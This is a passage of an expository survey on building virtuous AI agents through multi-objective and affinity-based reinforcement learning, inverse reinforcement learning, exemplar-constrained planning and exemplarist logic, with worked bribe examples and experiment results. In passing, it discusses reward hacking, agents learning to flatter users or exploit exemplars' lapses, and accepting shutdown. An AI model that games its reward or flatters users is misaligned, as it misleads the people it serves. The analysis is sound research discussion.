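The five scores also had few chances to conflict in the games. Of the 767 labels, 487 were for harm and 109 for cheating, while loyalty and authority had five each and sanctity had one. The differences between the profiles were correspondingly small. The liberal agent caused the least harm and the conservative agent the most, as their weights on care would predict, but the amount of cheating did not follow their weights on fairness.

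### Who chooses the trade-off?

A designer can also put off the choice. Some multi-objective methods learn a set of policies, and people pick one when they use the system. The office manager could compare sample letters from each policy and see how much less honest the kinder letters were. If she later changed her mind, she could switch policies without retraining the program. With a single reward, she would see only letters from the policy trained with the designer's weights.

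This becomes harder as the number of virtues grows. Vamplew and colleagues note that most methods are efficient only with a few objectives, and that most research uses two to four. BridgeWorld's three virtues would fit that range, but Aristotle discusses about a dozen. The manager would also find it difficult to compare policies that each had a dozen scores.

Even with two virtues, the designer would be choosing a single policy for all applicants. An applicant who is about to spend her savings on the same faulty ventilation needs to hear exactly what is wrong. Another may have given up the restaurant after her husband's death, and a list of faults would only hurt her. Telling these applicants apart takes practical wisdom. The designer could make the weights depend on the applicant's circumstances, but working out the right weights for each case is the original problem.

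Aristotle might also object to the scores. In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues of character, so a wise person's honesty already takes kindness into account. On this view, the blunt letter doesn't deserve a 10 for honesty as a virtue, because it shows only a willingness to state facts. Giving each trait its own objective assumes that one can measure honesty without asking whether the honest act was also kind.

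An agent can at least learn which trade-off a person prefers. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that Harland and colleagues built in 2023, which learns a set of policies on the Pareto front and watches how its user reacts to each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its estimate of what the user wants and switches to a policy that fits that estimate better. It is more responsive than an agent with fixed weights, but it would soon learn to write soothing letters rather than candid ones to an applicant who dislikes bad news.

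## Can an agent be given a preference for virtuous actions without changing its reward?

Affinity-based reinforcement learning leaves an agent's reward unchanged and adds a separate penalty for departing from a pattern of behaviour the designer has chosen, such as refusing nine bribes in ten. Its developers, at the University of Agder in Norway, want something besides the reward function to motivate virtuous behaviour. Their method gives agents strong preferences, but a large enough reward can usually outweigh them. In their most elaborate experiment, "virtue" is the name of a score that the agent has to reach.

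### From investors to immigration officers

The method began in finance, where programs that learn to manage investments usually learn only to maximise profit. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement learning with intrinsic affinity for personalized prosperity management*, wanted to take other preferences into account. According to Vishwanath and colleagues, they trained several agents with the same goal of maximising profit, but gave each a preference that matched a personality trait. A highly conscientious agent preferred to buy property, while an extraverted one preferred shares. Each customer then received a mixture of these agents' strategies suited to their personality.

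Vishwanath and colleagues, including Maree and Omlin, proposed in 2022 that agents could acquire honesty or bravery in a similar way by playing role-playing games. Their main example is the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player checks documents at the border of a fictional country and earns money for each correct decision. The wages pay for rent and other family expenses, and if the player makes too many mistakes, the family goes hungry, falls ill and eventually dies. Some illegal entrants offer bribes, and some of these entrants may be spies who want to overthrow the government.

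Vishwanath and colleagues prefer *Papers, Please* to the many games in which a writer scripts each moral dilemma, because its dilemmas arise from routine work. A spy first tests the border officer's loyalty after about 30 entrants, and by then the decision depends on the officer's savings, family and job. The researchers hypothesise that an agent that meets many such situations will become inclined towards particular virtues.

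They also sketch a simplified version with three places and eight actions, in which honesty means rejecting bribes and compassion means providing food and heat. The agent would receive only numbers, and they say it doesn't need to understand what a family is. The story is meant to help people interpret the numbers.

### A penalty for acting out of character

An ordinary agent maximises its expected reward. An affinity-based agent maximises

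J = expected reward − λL

L measures the gap between the agent's action probabilities and the prior, a set of action probabilities that the designer chose. To calculate L, the program subtracts the prior probability of each action from the agent's own, squares the differences and averages them. λ (lambda) determines how much the gap matters. If the agent matches the prior exactly, L is 0 and only the reward counts.

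Other researchers had used similar penalties to speed up learning. One version penalises an agent for not choosing all actions equally often, which makes it explore. Another penalises the agent's Kullback–Leibler divergence from any prior the designer chooses. Maree and Omlin instead used the penalty to give the agent a lasting preference. Unlike Wu and Lin's ethics shaping, their method does not change the reward, and the designer specifies the reference behaviour directly.

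### What does a bribe have to be worth?

Suppose an officer can refuse a bribe or take it, and taking it pays Δ more. The prior refuses with probability 0.9, and the agent refuses with probability *q*. With two actions, both gaps are the same size, so L = (*q* − 0.9)². Leaving out a constant, the agent maximises

J = (1 − *q*)Δ − λ(*q* − 0.9)²

The best *q* is where the slope of J is zero:

−Δ − 2λ(*q* − 0.9) = 0, so *q* = 0.9 − Δ/(2λ)

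If this gives a negative number, the best *q* is 0. With λ = 5, a bribe of 1 lowers the probability of refusal to 0.8, and a bribe of 10 lowers it to 0. The officer takes every bribe worth 9 or more. Doubling λ raises this threshold to 18.

The penalty works like a bonus for refusing that increases as the agent moves away from the prior. At *q* = 0.8, the bonus rate is 2 × 5 × 0.1 = 1, which exactly offsets a bribe of 1. At *q* = 0, it reaches its maximum of 9, so a larger bribe always outweighs it.

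The shape of the penalty matters too. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest replacing the squared gap with a formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The odds of refusal would then start at 9 to 1 for a worthless bribe, and a bribe of Δ would divide them by e^(Δ/λ). The table compares both versions with a flat penalty of 5 for each bribe taken, which is an ordinary change to the reward:

| Value of the bribe | Refusals with a flat penalty of 5 | Refusals with the squared gap, λ = 5 | Refusals with the Kullback–Leibler penalty, λ = 5 |
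|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

With the flat penalty, the officer, like the clerk, takes a bribe only if it is larger than the penalty. With either affinity, the officer takes some bribes even when they are worth nothing, because the prior assigns a one-in-ten probability to accepting a bribe.

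A designer could set the prior's probability of refusal to 1. With the squared gap and λ = 5, the officer would still take a tenth of bribes worth 1. But with the Kullback–Leibler penalty, any chance of taking a bribe would make the penalty infinite, so the officer would refuse every bribe, however large. The preference would then be a prohibition, and the designer could no longer balance it against the reward.

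### Nine bribes in ten

Vishwanath and colleagues imagine a prior that favours honesty 95 per cent of the time and loyalty 5 per cent. They would classify an agent that follows it as honest compared with one trained to be more loyal. That comparison is fair, but frequency is a poor measure of a person's honesty. An officer who refuses nine bribes in ten is not honest. A moderately honest person might distort the truth slightly in many conversations, whereas this agent would be completely honest in 95 per cent of cases and not at all honest in the rest.

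The method suited finance better because investments are divisible. An investor can partly satisfy two preferences by putting 60 per cent of her money in property and 40 per cent in shares. An officer must either accept an envelope or refuse it, so mixing an honest agent with a loyal one produces an officer who alternates between the two, like the program that tossed a coin before writing each rejection letter.

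The original penalty also has a loophole because it is global, meaning it compares the prior with the agent's average behaviour across many situations. Suppose the officer is offered ten bribes, nine worth 1 and one worth 100. If it refuses the nine small bribes and takes the large one, it has refused 90 per cent of the bribes, exactly as the prior requires. L is then 0, so raising λ makes no difference.

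Vishwanath and colleagues suggest a prior that depends on the situation, which would close this loophole. In their example, a sick relative might prompt an officer to consider bravery half the time, and a dying relative more often. They see this as a route to practical wisdom. But the designer would first have to work out what each situation calls for, as with weights that vary from one applicant to the next, so the practical wisdom would still be the designer's.

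### The border post and the pizza round

In an experiment published in 2024, Vishwanath and Omlin first tested the proposal in their own version of *Papers, Please*. The agent played an officer who earned a salary for processing entrants correctly and paid a penalty for mistakes. Each day it had to decide whether to feed the family or heat the home, and bribes sometimes made these easier to pay for. They reported that the affinities steered the agent towards refusing bribes and feeding the family whenever possible, while still saving money.

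They also found that changing the method's settings produced different configurations of virtuous behaviour. This fits the bribe calculation, in which the same prior can produce an officer who refuses 80 per cent of bribes or none, depending on λ and the size of the bribe. A designer therefore has to know roughly how large the temptations will be before choosing λ. Vishwanath and Omlin later described the experiment as limited, because it resolved only one moral dilemma and gave the agent few actions.

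Their next version, "localized" affinity-based reinforcement learning, made the prior depend on the agent's state. In a simulated pizza delivery round in Manhattan, they found that they could give the agent different preferences in different parts of the grid. The 2022 proposal had a similar example, a delivery van that prefers right turns because they are safer, even if the route is longer. Such a preference makes an agent depart from the shortest route for a reason that isn't in the reward. A preference for honesty would also have to change the agent's actions for a reason outside the reward, but the delivery round involved no conflict between virtues.

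### Two players in a relationship

The most ambitious test is *Fog of Love*, published by Vishwanath and Omlin in June 2026 and based on a board game about a couple. Each player has personal goals for some of six traits: discipline, curiosity, extraversion, sensitivity, gentleness and sincerity. Both players must also reach a satisfaction score of 30, which represents the health of the relationship.

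A game lasts 100 scenes. In each one, both players choose at the same time from the same three options. An option can raise or lower several traits as well as satisfaction, and the program generates these effects at random. Satisfaction usually rises if both players choose the same option and falls if they choose differently. The couple may therefore have to choose between pursuing their own goals and agreeing with each other.

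Each player receives 44 numbers, which makes 88 in total:

- the player's own seven goals, one for each trait and one for satisfaction
- the current scores of both players, seven each
- the effects of the three options, seven each
- the effects on satisfaction of matching and of not matching

Neither player can see the other's goals. A player earns a point for choosing an option that moves one of its scores towards its goal and loses a point for choosing one that moves a score away from it.

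The baseline agents learn by multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard method for training several agents together. Each agent has two neural networks: an actor that chooses its actions, and a critic that estimates how good those actions are given the other agent's actions. The affinity-based agents use the same method with the penalty added.

To give a player a preference for gentleness, the program does the following in each scene:

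1. It checks whether the player has a gentleness goal and hasn't reached it yet. If not, there is no preference in that scene.
2. It looks through the options in order and stops at the first one that moves gentleness in the right direction.
3. It sets the prior to 0.6 for that option and 0.2 for each of the others.

In Vishwanath and Omlin's example, the second option raises gentleness but lowers satisfaction. The player's probabilities for the three options are 0.32, 0.05 and 0.63. These differ from the prior by 0.12, −0.55 and 0.43, so L is about 0.17. With λ = 5, the value they used for trait preferences, the penalty is about 0.84, slightly less than the one point the player can earn by moving a score in the right direction.

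### A preference for nothing

Vishwanath and Omlin compared players with preferences for traits, players with preferences for an option's position on the list, and players with no preference. "Goal error" is the total distance from the goals that a player missed.

| Players' preferences | Goals reached | Goal error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no penalty | 39% | 77.7 | 29.7 |
| All options equally | 57% | 26.4 | 34.8 |
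| Both prefer the second option | 69% | 17.6 | 23.7 |
| One prefers the third option, the other the first | 49% | 34.3 | 44.8 |
| Both prefer discipline | 58% | 60.2 | 35.4 |
| Both prefer gentleness | 63% | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| One prefers sensitivity, the other sincerity | 60% | 34.0 | 34.5 |
| One prefers extraversion, the other curiosity | 61% | 30.7 | 35.3 |
| Both prefer satisfaction (λ = 1,000) | 65% | 13.1 | −8.0 |

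Trait preferences clearly worked in one respect. Players reached the goal for their preferred trait in 98 or 99 per cent of cases, compared with 51 to 53 per cent for any given trait among baseline players. Vishwanath and Omlin regard this as their most significant result.

Most of the improvement in overall success over the baseline probably came from wider exploration. Some players had an equal prior, which favours no trait and penalises them for not choosing the three options with equal frequency. They reached 57 per cent of their goals, nearly as many as players with trait preferences, and had a lower goal error than any of them. Vishwanath and Omlin similarly compare the equal prior to the penalties that programmers use to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely.

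In the pair that reached the most goals, both players preferred the second option. Because the program generates the options at random, this preference had no moral content. It helped the players because it made them choose the same option, which raised their satisfaction. If always choosing the second option scores higher than gentleness, the score is hard to accept as a measure of virtue.

Even 99 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a fixed rule, "choose the first option that helps", would probably do at least as well without any training. If a player needed 5 points of sincerity and only a third of the 100 scenes contained an option that raised it, the player would still have about 33 opportunities. It would take about 20 of them by following the prior, if the preference stayed active. Other choices would sometimes lose it a point, but it would have plenty of time to make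 up the loss.

The trait preferences also agree with the reward, which already gives players a point for moving towards their goals. In *Fog of Love*, a player with a preference for gentleness is meant to concentrate on one of several traits for which it already earns points, whereas the bribed officer has to choose between money and honesty. Concentrating on one trait can mean giving up points for another, but it doesn't test whether the player would still follow its preference if it were rewarded for acting against it.

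Vishwanath and Omlin also gave players several preferences at once. When Player 2 preferred all six traits and Player 1 preferred none, Player 2 reached 86 per cent of its trait goals. They suggest that conflicts between the traits kept it from reaching more. But when Player 1 had the same six preferences and Player 2 had none, Player 1 reached 98 per cent. The rules treat the players alike, so differences between training runs may explain much of the gap. Both figures are averages of only seven trials.

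### Paying for cooperation

Players that preferred satisfaction reached their satisfaction goal 95 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the baseline, and did about as well as the baseline on their trait goals. But their average reward fell from 29.7 to −8.0. Vishwanath and Omlin argue that these players were not playing badly, since they preferred agreement with their partner to a higher reward.

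This preference needed a λ of 1,000 instead of 5. In the bribe example, that would raise the smallest bribe the officer always accepts from 9 to 1,800, and a bribe of 1 would lower the probability of refusal only from 0.9 to 0.8995. The officer would follow the prior almost exactly, with little influence from the reward.

Vishwanath and Omlin varied the penalty strength λ from 0.001 to 100,000 to find out how much encouragement the players needed. As λ increased, satisfaction success approached 100 per cent, while the average reward steadily fell. Overall success peaked twice, at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1,000. They think the first peak came from the general benefits of a weak penalty, since the penalty had little effect on cooperation at that strength. Above 10,000, they expect the penalty to obstruct learning. By contrast, the 2022 proposal claimed that such penalties never hinder convergence on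 a policy.

### Gentleness of minus three

The players' trait goals are random, and some are negative. In Vishwanath and Omlin's example, Player 1 has to reach +5 for sincerity and −3 for gentleness, while Player 2 has to reach −4 for sincerity. If Player 2 had a preference for "sincerity", the program would steer it towards insincere choices and count −4 as a success.

The goals don't represent a golden mean either. A player with a gentleness goal of 4 succeeds with a score of 5, and would also succeed with 40 under the same definition. The traits also differ only in name, so swapping the labels "gentleness" and "discipline" throughout would change nothing.

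Vishwanath and Omlin defend their use of the word "virtue" by appealing to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. He held that virtues belong to social practices, meaning cooperative human activities with their own rules and aims. In chess, for example, they include analytic skill and strategic imagination. Vishwanath and Omlin argue that the numbers in *Fog of Love* are virtues in this sense because they help players succeed at the game. They add that AI virtues are purely functional, and that because current AI can't reflect on how it uses them, engineers must do so instead.

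But a chess player's analytic skill helps in every game. In *Fog of Love*, the cards a player draws before the game can make a trait something to acquire in one game and something to get rid of in the next. The board game's own term, "trait goal", therefore describes these numbers better than "virtue" does.

### Why not just change the reward?

Vishwanath and Omlin make two practical arguments for affinities that don't depend on calling these scores virtues. Ghasemi and Crowley include the method in their roadmap for virtuous agents.

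The first argument is that designers need to do less work on the reward. Extra rewards can backfire, as they did for the bicycle rider that went in circles. If an officer earned a bonus for every bribe it refused, it might learn to attract more bribes. An agent can't accumulate reward from an affinity in this way, because the most it can do is reduce the penalty to 0.

This method shifts some of the design work from the reward to the prior and λ, which the designer still has to choose. In *Fog of Love*, the right λ was 200 times larger for one preference than for the others. The program that set the trait preferences was also custom-made and used the same goals and option effects as the reward.

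The second argument is that the agent's behaviour becomes easier to understand. In his dissertation, *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Maree (2023) notes that reinforcement learning has become more opaque as its algorithms have become more complex. A prior of 0.9 for refusing bribes is much easier to read than thousands of network weights. In *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models*, Maree and Omlin (2022) distinguish interpretation, in which a person reasons about a model's behaviour, from explanation, which represents the model's workings in symbols. A prior helps with interpretation because people can see from it what kind of behaviour to expect.

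But the prior records what the designer wanted, and the agent may act differently. With λ = 5, officers with the same prior refuse 80 per cent of bribes worth 1 and none worth 10. Someone who read only the prior would expect them to be fairly honest in both cases. To find out how the officers behave, the reader would have to watch them or also work out the effect of the reward.

### Is the prior a role model?

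Vishwanath and Omlin compare the prior to a role model because it favours actions that a virtuous person would choose in a similar situation. The comparison works best for habits. Like Aristotle's beginner, a new officer might copy an experienced colleague's refusals before understanding the reasons for them.

If the colleague refuses an envelope but accepts a cake, the new officer can also ask why and apply the answer to a third gift. The agent's prior contains only probabilities, so the agent can't get a reason from it when a situation comes up that the designer didn't foresee.

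In *Fog of Love*, the role model is a short piece of code that checks one trait at a time. Suppose the first and third options both raise gentleness, but the first damages the relationship and the third improves it. The code favours the first because it stops at the first option that raises gentleness, whereas a gentle person would presumably choose the third.

Vishwanath and Omlin also liken the balance between the prior and the reward to Aristotle's golden mean. With λ = 5 and a bribe of 4, the officer takes half of all bribes, which few people would call the golden mean of honesty. Aristotle said that some acts, such as theft, are wrong in any amount.

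They reply that people don't have to copy a role model completely, since everyone faces different challenges and pursues virtue in their own way. That is true, and a shy teacher can learn from a bold one without becoming bold. But she departs from the example because her circumstances or abilities are different, whereas the officer departs from the prior because of the reward, and departs furthest when the bribe is largest.

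## Can an agent become virtuous by imitating good behaviour?

An affinity gives an agent a role model that the designer writes by hand as a set of probabilities. An agent can also learn from records of what good people did, which is closer to how Aristotle thought beginners learn. The agent can learn good habits from such records, but they seldom show why a person acted well, and they give no direct guidance in situations the person never faced.

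### Three uses for an honest clerk

Suppose the licensing office has recorded everything an honest clerk did in twenty years. A programmer could use the records in three ways:

- *Copy the actions.* A network learns to predict what the clerk would do in each situation, and the agent does that.
- *Infer the goal.* A program looks for a reward function that would make the clerk's conduct the best policy, and then trains an agent on that reward. This is inverse reinforcement learning, so called because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour.
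- *Restrict the planner.* The agent keeps its own task and plans as usual, but it may take only actions that the clerk took in the same situation.

Copying is the simplest method, but the agent may copy the wrong feature of a good example. An agent trained on the records of a clerk who refused every envelope and accepted the occasional cake may learn to refuse paper and accept food. It would then turn away a thank-you card and accept a cake tin full of banknotes. More records help only if they include cases like these.

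*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) argues more broadly that systems which take only learning and habituation from virtue ethics lose consistency and predictability. That criticism seems to apply to the copying network, since nobody can easily tell which feature it has learned until it encounters a case like the cake tin.

### Six virtues and no machine

Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, made an early case for inferring the goal. They built no agent and ran no experiment, but they described in some detail what a virtuous machine would need. They took the four cardinal virtues and added two more from Aristotle:

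| Virtue | What it would mean for a machine |
|---|---|
| Practical wisdom | noticing what a situation calls for and doing it |
| Justice | dealing fairly and obeying the law, but not blindly: a car may finally cross a light that has been red for three hours |
| Temperance | not pursuing reward without limit |
| Courage | weighing risks sensibly, and accepting being switched off for a good reason |
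| Gentleness | being slow to anger, though a robot tutor may still scold a student |
| Friendship to humans | wishing people well for their own sake |

Berberich and Diepold's argument relies most on temperance. They claim that a temperate superintelligence would not want to improve itself without limit. They add that it would not want to remove its temperance, because temperance would be part of its character. This almost follows from the meaning of the word, and the hard part is producing a temperate machine. Their learning method makes that harder, because it trains the agent to maximise its expected return.

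For practical wisdom, they adopt three abilities from the philosopher Shannon Vallor:

- *Moral attention* is noticing that a situation calls for action. Riding a bus is usually morally trivial, but that changes when an elderly woman gets on and all the seats are taken. Someone who has noticed her will have little trouble deciding what to do.
- *Moral concern* has to extend to the right beings, to the right degree. A service robot that gave everyone's needs equal weight would soon leave its owner's luxury apartment for a disaster zone.
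- *Prudential judgement* chooses the fitting action, which lies between the extremes.

Moral attention is a useful addition to the list of requirements. In BridgeWorld, each request went straight to the virtue it concerned, so no agent had to notice that someone needed help.

Berberich and Diepold argue that nobody can program practical wisdom in advance, because it comes from realistic experience. But emergencies are rare, and staging them is either dangerous or unrealistic, so Berberich and Diepold conclude that good simulations may be the best option. They expect a moral reward function to come from other people's reactions, from the agent's reflection on its own past actions, and from exemplars.

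### Two traders with the same record

To learn from exemplars, they propose the following steps:

1. *Collect conduct.* Researchers record what exemplars do in many realistic situations.
2. *Infer the reward.* Inverse reinforcement learning finds the exemplar's most probable reward function.
3. *Train the agent.* The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise that reward.

An agent that infers values from behaviour can adapt better than one that only copies it. If it had inferred a dislike of hurting babies, and could see where they were, it would find a new route when someone moved them, unlike Wu and Lin's milk robot. Berberich and Diepold also hope this approach will reduce reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its developers never intended, because the developers would no longer have to write down their moral intentions as a formula.

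The trouble is that the same conduct can fit very different rewards. Suppose a trader sells flour and can give full or short measure. Short measure earns an extra £2 per sale, but an inspector checks half of all sales and fines cheats £10. A fearful trader cares only about money. An honest one also cares about money, but counts each act of cheating as a loss of 20. Short measure would change their expected rewards as follows:

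| Trader | Inspector checks half of all sales | No inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful | 2 − 5 = −3 | +2 |
| Honest | 2 − 5 − 20 = −23 | 2 − 20 = −18 |

The honest trader and the fearful trader both always give full measure while the inspector is at work, so a record of their sales, however long, fits both rewards perfectly. If the inspector then retires, an agent trained on the fearful trader's reward will cheat every customer. Only the honest trader gives full measure for its own sake, as Aristotle requires of a virtuous agent.

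Other rewards also fit the record of the trader's behaviour. If every action earned 0, all conduct would be equally good, including the trader's. The trader's reward could also include potential-based shaping, but this ambiguity is harmless because shaping doesn't change the best policy.

To find the most probable reward, the program must therefore start with assumptions about which rewards are likely. If the designer assumes that people mostly want money, the program will infer that a trader acts out of fear, but it may infer that the same trader is honest if the starting assumption is that most people are decent.

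Researchers could watch the trader when the inspector is away, but the trader would still be under observation. Berberich and Diepold consider using old texts such as Plutarch's *Lives*, but think them too small a sample and too remote from modern situations. They propose crowdsourcing a "modern 'Plutarch'" by recording how volunteers act in benchmark situations. They expect volunteers who know they are being recorded to behave better than usual. That would give the agent better actions to learn from, but it would also make it harder to tell honest people from fearful ones.

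Ghasemi and Crowley place inverse reinforcement learning on the consequentialist side of machine ethics. This classification fits the proposal because the program turns the exemplar's character into a reward function that the agent then maximises.

### Keeping to what exemplars did

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, made no attempt to infer motives. They wanted to keep an agent's task separate from its ethics, because small changes to a reward function can change behaviour unpredictably, and because a single reward forces the designer to convert moral considerations into the same units as the task. In their approach, a moral principle ρ sorts policies into moral and immoral ones, and the agent uses the most valuable moral policy:

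maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

V(π) is how well policy π does at the task. Svegliato and colleagues wrote a principle for each of three theories. Under divine command theory, the agent must never enter a forbidden state. Under prima facie duties, a theory on which duties can conflict, the agent may neglect its duties only up to a set total penalty. For virtue ethics, the designer supplies a set M of moral trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions performed by an exemplar. Then

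α(*s*, *a*) is true if some trajectory in M includes taking action *a* in state *s*

ρ(π) is true if α(*s*, π(*s*)) is true in every state *s*

If every exemplar refused bribes, the agent can't take one, however much it would earn. Most affinities are weaker than this constraint, because a large enough bribe outweighs them.

But the agent still chooses among the permitted actions by what suits its task. Suppose one exemplary clerk sees people without appointments but closes at three, and another insists on appointments but stays until six. An agent whose task rewards short hours and few visitors could insist on appointments and close at three. Each of its actions would have a good precedent, but it would serve the public worse than either clerk does.

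A single lapse does even more damage. If one exemplar took one bribe in twenty years, α is true for taking a bribe in that state, and an agent whose goal is money will take a bribe whenever it is in that state.

### Where no exemplar has been

Suppose the state records the size of the bribe, and no exemplar was ever offered £500. Then α is false both for accepting the money and for refusing it. The definition requires a permitted action in every state, so this one gap means no policy counts as moral. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable".

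Their method of calculation is less strict. It uses the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and sets this number to 0 for any action without a precedent. Some states may then have no action with a precedent, as long as the agent never reaches them. The clerk agent would have to avoid any course of action that might lead to a £500 offer, perhaps by never opening the office. If it can't rule out such an offer, there is again no solution. The driving experiments must have used this weaker version, because the cautious exemplars never drive above the speed limit and so set no precedent for those states. Under the strict definition, that alone would have left the car without a policy.

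When no solution exists, Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the moral implications, then change the task model or the ethical requirements if that seems safe. In practice, someone would have to supply an exemplar who refuses £500.

A person who had learned from the honest clerk would see without such help that £500 is the same kind of offer as £50. Svegliato and colleagues describe virtue ethics in terms of what a virtuous person does in a "similar situation", but their formula requires the same state. A designer could relax the formula to cover states that are close enough, but she would then have to decide that the size of a bribe makes no difference and that a fire in the building does. Making such judgements is much of what practical wisdom is for.

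### The price of good driving

Svegliato and colleagues tested all three principles on a simulated car crossing a city. The car could drive 10 mph below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it, and each road had a 20 per cent chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. Its reward depended on travel time. They measured the "price of morality", the largest loss of task value in any state compared with a car that had no ethics. The table gives this price on three trips, as a percentage of the unrestricted car's value:

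| Principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command: no speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command: no speeding, and slow down for heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties: strictest tolerance | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties: loosest tolerance | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue: cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue: cautious and proactive exemplars | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

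Much of this disadvantage comes from obeying the speed limit, which the car without ethics exceeds. On the first trip, obeying the limit accounts for about 15 of the cautious car's 21 percentage points.

The cautious exemplars reduced the car's performance on every trip by exactly as much as the longer list of divine commands. Svegliato and colleagues specified these exemplars by rule, as driving at the limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic, and don't mention using recordings of human drivers. The list of forbidden states leaves the car with the same choice of speeds, so in this test the virtue principle had the same effect as a short list of prohibitions.

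The proactive exemplars also avoid highways and crowded places such as the school and the college. On one trip, the car took five roads instead of three to get from home to the office. The model doesn't account for the time of day, so the car would make the same detour at midnight.

The rise in price is hard to reconcile with the definition. An extra trajectory can only add permitted actions, so the price should stay the same or fall. Svegliato and colleagues report that it increases with more moral trajectories, and on the second trip it more than quadrupled. The proactive exemplars must have further restricted the agent's actions instead of giving it more examples to choose from.

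They also ran a user study with seven experts in planning and robotics. Each expert had to make the car follow a set of speed requirements, once by changing its reward and once by filling in the duties framework. With the framework, the work took 24 minutes on average, and every policy was optimal and met the requirements. With the reward, it took 45 minutes, and most of the policies failed. This is encouraging for separating ethics from the task, though the sample was small. Nobody used the virtue framework, so the study didn't test whether developers can choose good exemplars.

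Svegliato and colleagues describe their frameworks as simplified and encourage others to build more nuanced ones. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, added frameworks for settings that require a "moral community", a concept from moral philosophy.

### Can a student surpass the teacher?

According to Stenseke, the philosopher Bauer objects that an agent that learns by imitation will only be as virtuous as its exemplars, and may be unaware of widely accepted principles. Stenseke compares this to the way AI systems trained on human data inherit biases and discriminate, and notes that a principle of equality might have prevented such discrimination. But he suspects that imitators can sometimes do better than their models. A student may have better judgement or more willpower than the teacher, and people can learn from bad examples how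 not to behave.

A program can behave better than the people it imitates, depending on how it imitates them. Suppose ten clerks each accept one bribe in ten, at unpredictable moments. A program that copies their most common response will refuse every bribe, and so behave better than any of them. But it will also copy any mistake that most of them usually make.

Inverse reinforcement learning might identify a teacher's values despite her weakness of will. If she tries to be patient but sometimes snaps, the program could infer that she values patience and treat the outbursts as mistakes, but it could also infer that she enjoys an occasional outburst. The restricted planner does worst because its exemplars' conduct is its only moral standard, so it can exploit every lapse.

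To judge better than its examples, an agent has to learn from something else as well. It also has to know that an example is bad to learn from it as a bad example. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest starting with deliberately incomplete exemplars, such as human demonstrations or simple rules like avoiding clearly harmful actions, and letting the agent refine its virtues through interaction. This is sensible when no ideal model is available. But through interaction the agent learns to do whatever earns good feedback, as in BridgeWorld, where praise made agents reckless.

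Someone also has to choose the exemplar. People may disagree sharply about who is virtuous, as Stenseke points out, and a developer's choice reflects the developer's own character. Stenseke credits the philosopher Tonkens with asking who counts as a virtuous engineer. Berberich and Diepold suggest that each culture could elect its exemplars. A vote would settle whose conduct to record, but the winner could still be corrupt, since an office full of corrupt clerks might well elect the most generous of them.

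If people cannot agree on a suitable exemplar, Stenseke suggests giving the agent an explicit goal instead, though the developer must choose that too. Agents could also find their own exemplars. Those in BridgeWorld copied whoever had the higher score, while *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) defines admiration in formal logic.

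## How does a logic-based agent decide whom to admire and what to copy?

The agent that Govindarajulu and colleagues describe admires another agent if it is pleased by something the other did and believes that the act had good results overall. After enough admired acts, it copies the other's traits. They took the idea of learning virtue through admiration from Linda Zagzebski, who uses admirable people to define good results, but they define admiration by good results instead.

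### Pointing before defining

People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew its atomic structure. They could point to samples, and "gold" meant whatever was the same stuff as the samples. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this idea into a theory of direct reference. On their theory, people can refer to gold even if they describe it wrongly, and those who can't recognise it can rely on others who can.

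Zagzebski (2010), in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, defines goodness in the same way. She says a good person is a person like *that*, pointing to someone such as Confucius or Francis of Assisi. Nobody has to know beforehand what makes these people good. Stories about them and psychological research can reveal it later, as chemistry revealed the nature of water.

Admiration picks out the exemplars, and Zagzebski defines the other moral concepts by referring to them:

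- A virtue is a trait we admire in an admirable person.
- A right act is what an admirable person would take the balance of reasons to favour.
- A good state of affairs is one at which admirable people aim.
- A good life is one that admirable people desire.

Exemplarism should appeal to programmers because an exemplarist can start without a list of virtues. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) points out that anyone who automates virtue ethics has to commit to a particular theory of the virtues, although virtue ethicists disagree about which traits are virtues and what each one means.

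But Zagzebski trusts admiration only if it survives reflection and other people's criticism, and she accepts that a whole community could still admire the wrong people. In a later article, *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, Zagzebski (2013) also advises people to imitate an exemplar's character before imitating particular acts. She admires Captain Scott, who died on his expedition to the South Pole, and wants to be the kind of person who could make such a journey, though she has no wish to go there herself.

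Zagzebski compares a moral theory to a map of the world. The theory helps people understand morality but doesn't give them directions for every decision, and a program needs those directions too.

### A language for beliefs and events

Govindarajulu and colleagues set out their definitions in a preprint dated December 2018 and presented the paper at a conference in 2019 with a fourth author, Vasanth Sarathy. Their formal language, the deontic cognitive event calculus, combines obligations ("deontic"), mental states such as belief ("cognitive"), and the event calculus, a standard logic for reasoning about change.

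In the event calculus, a fluent is a state of the world that can start or end, such as "the office is open". Events start and end fluents. The larger calculus adds operators for what agents believe, know, desire and intend. For example,

**B**(clerk, Monday, holds(unsafe kitchen, Monday))

means that on Monday the clerk believes the kitchen is unsafe. Operators can be nested, so a formula can also express that the applicant believes the clerk knows about the kitchen.

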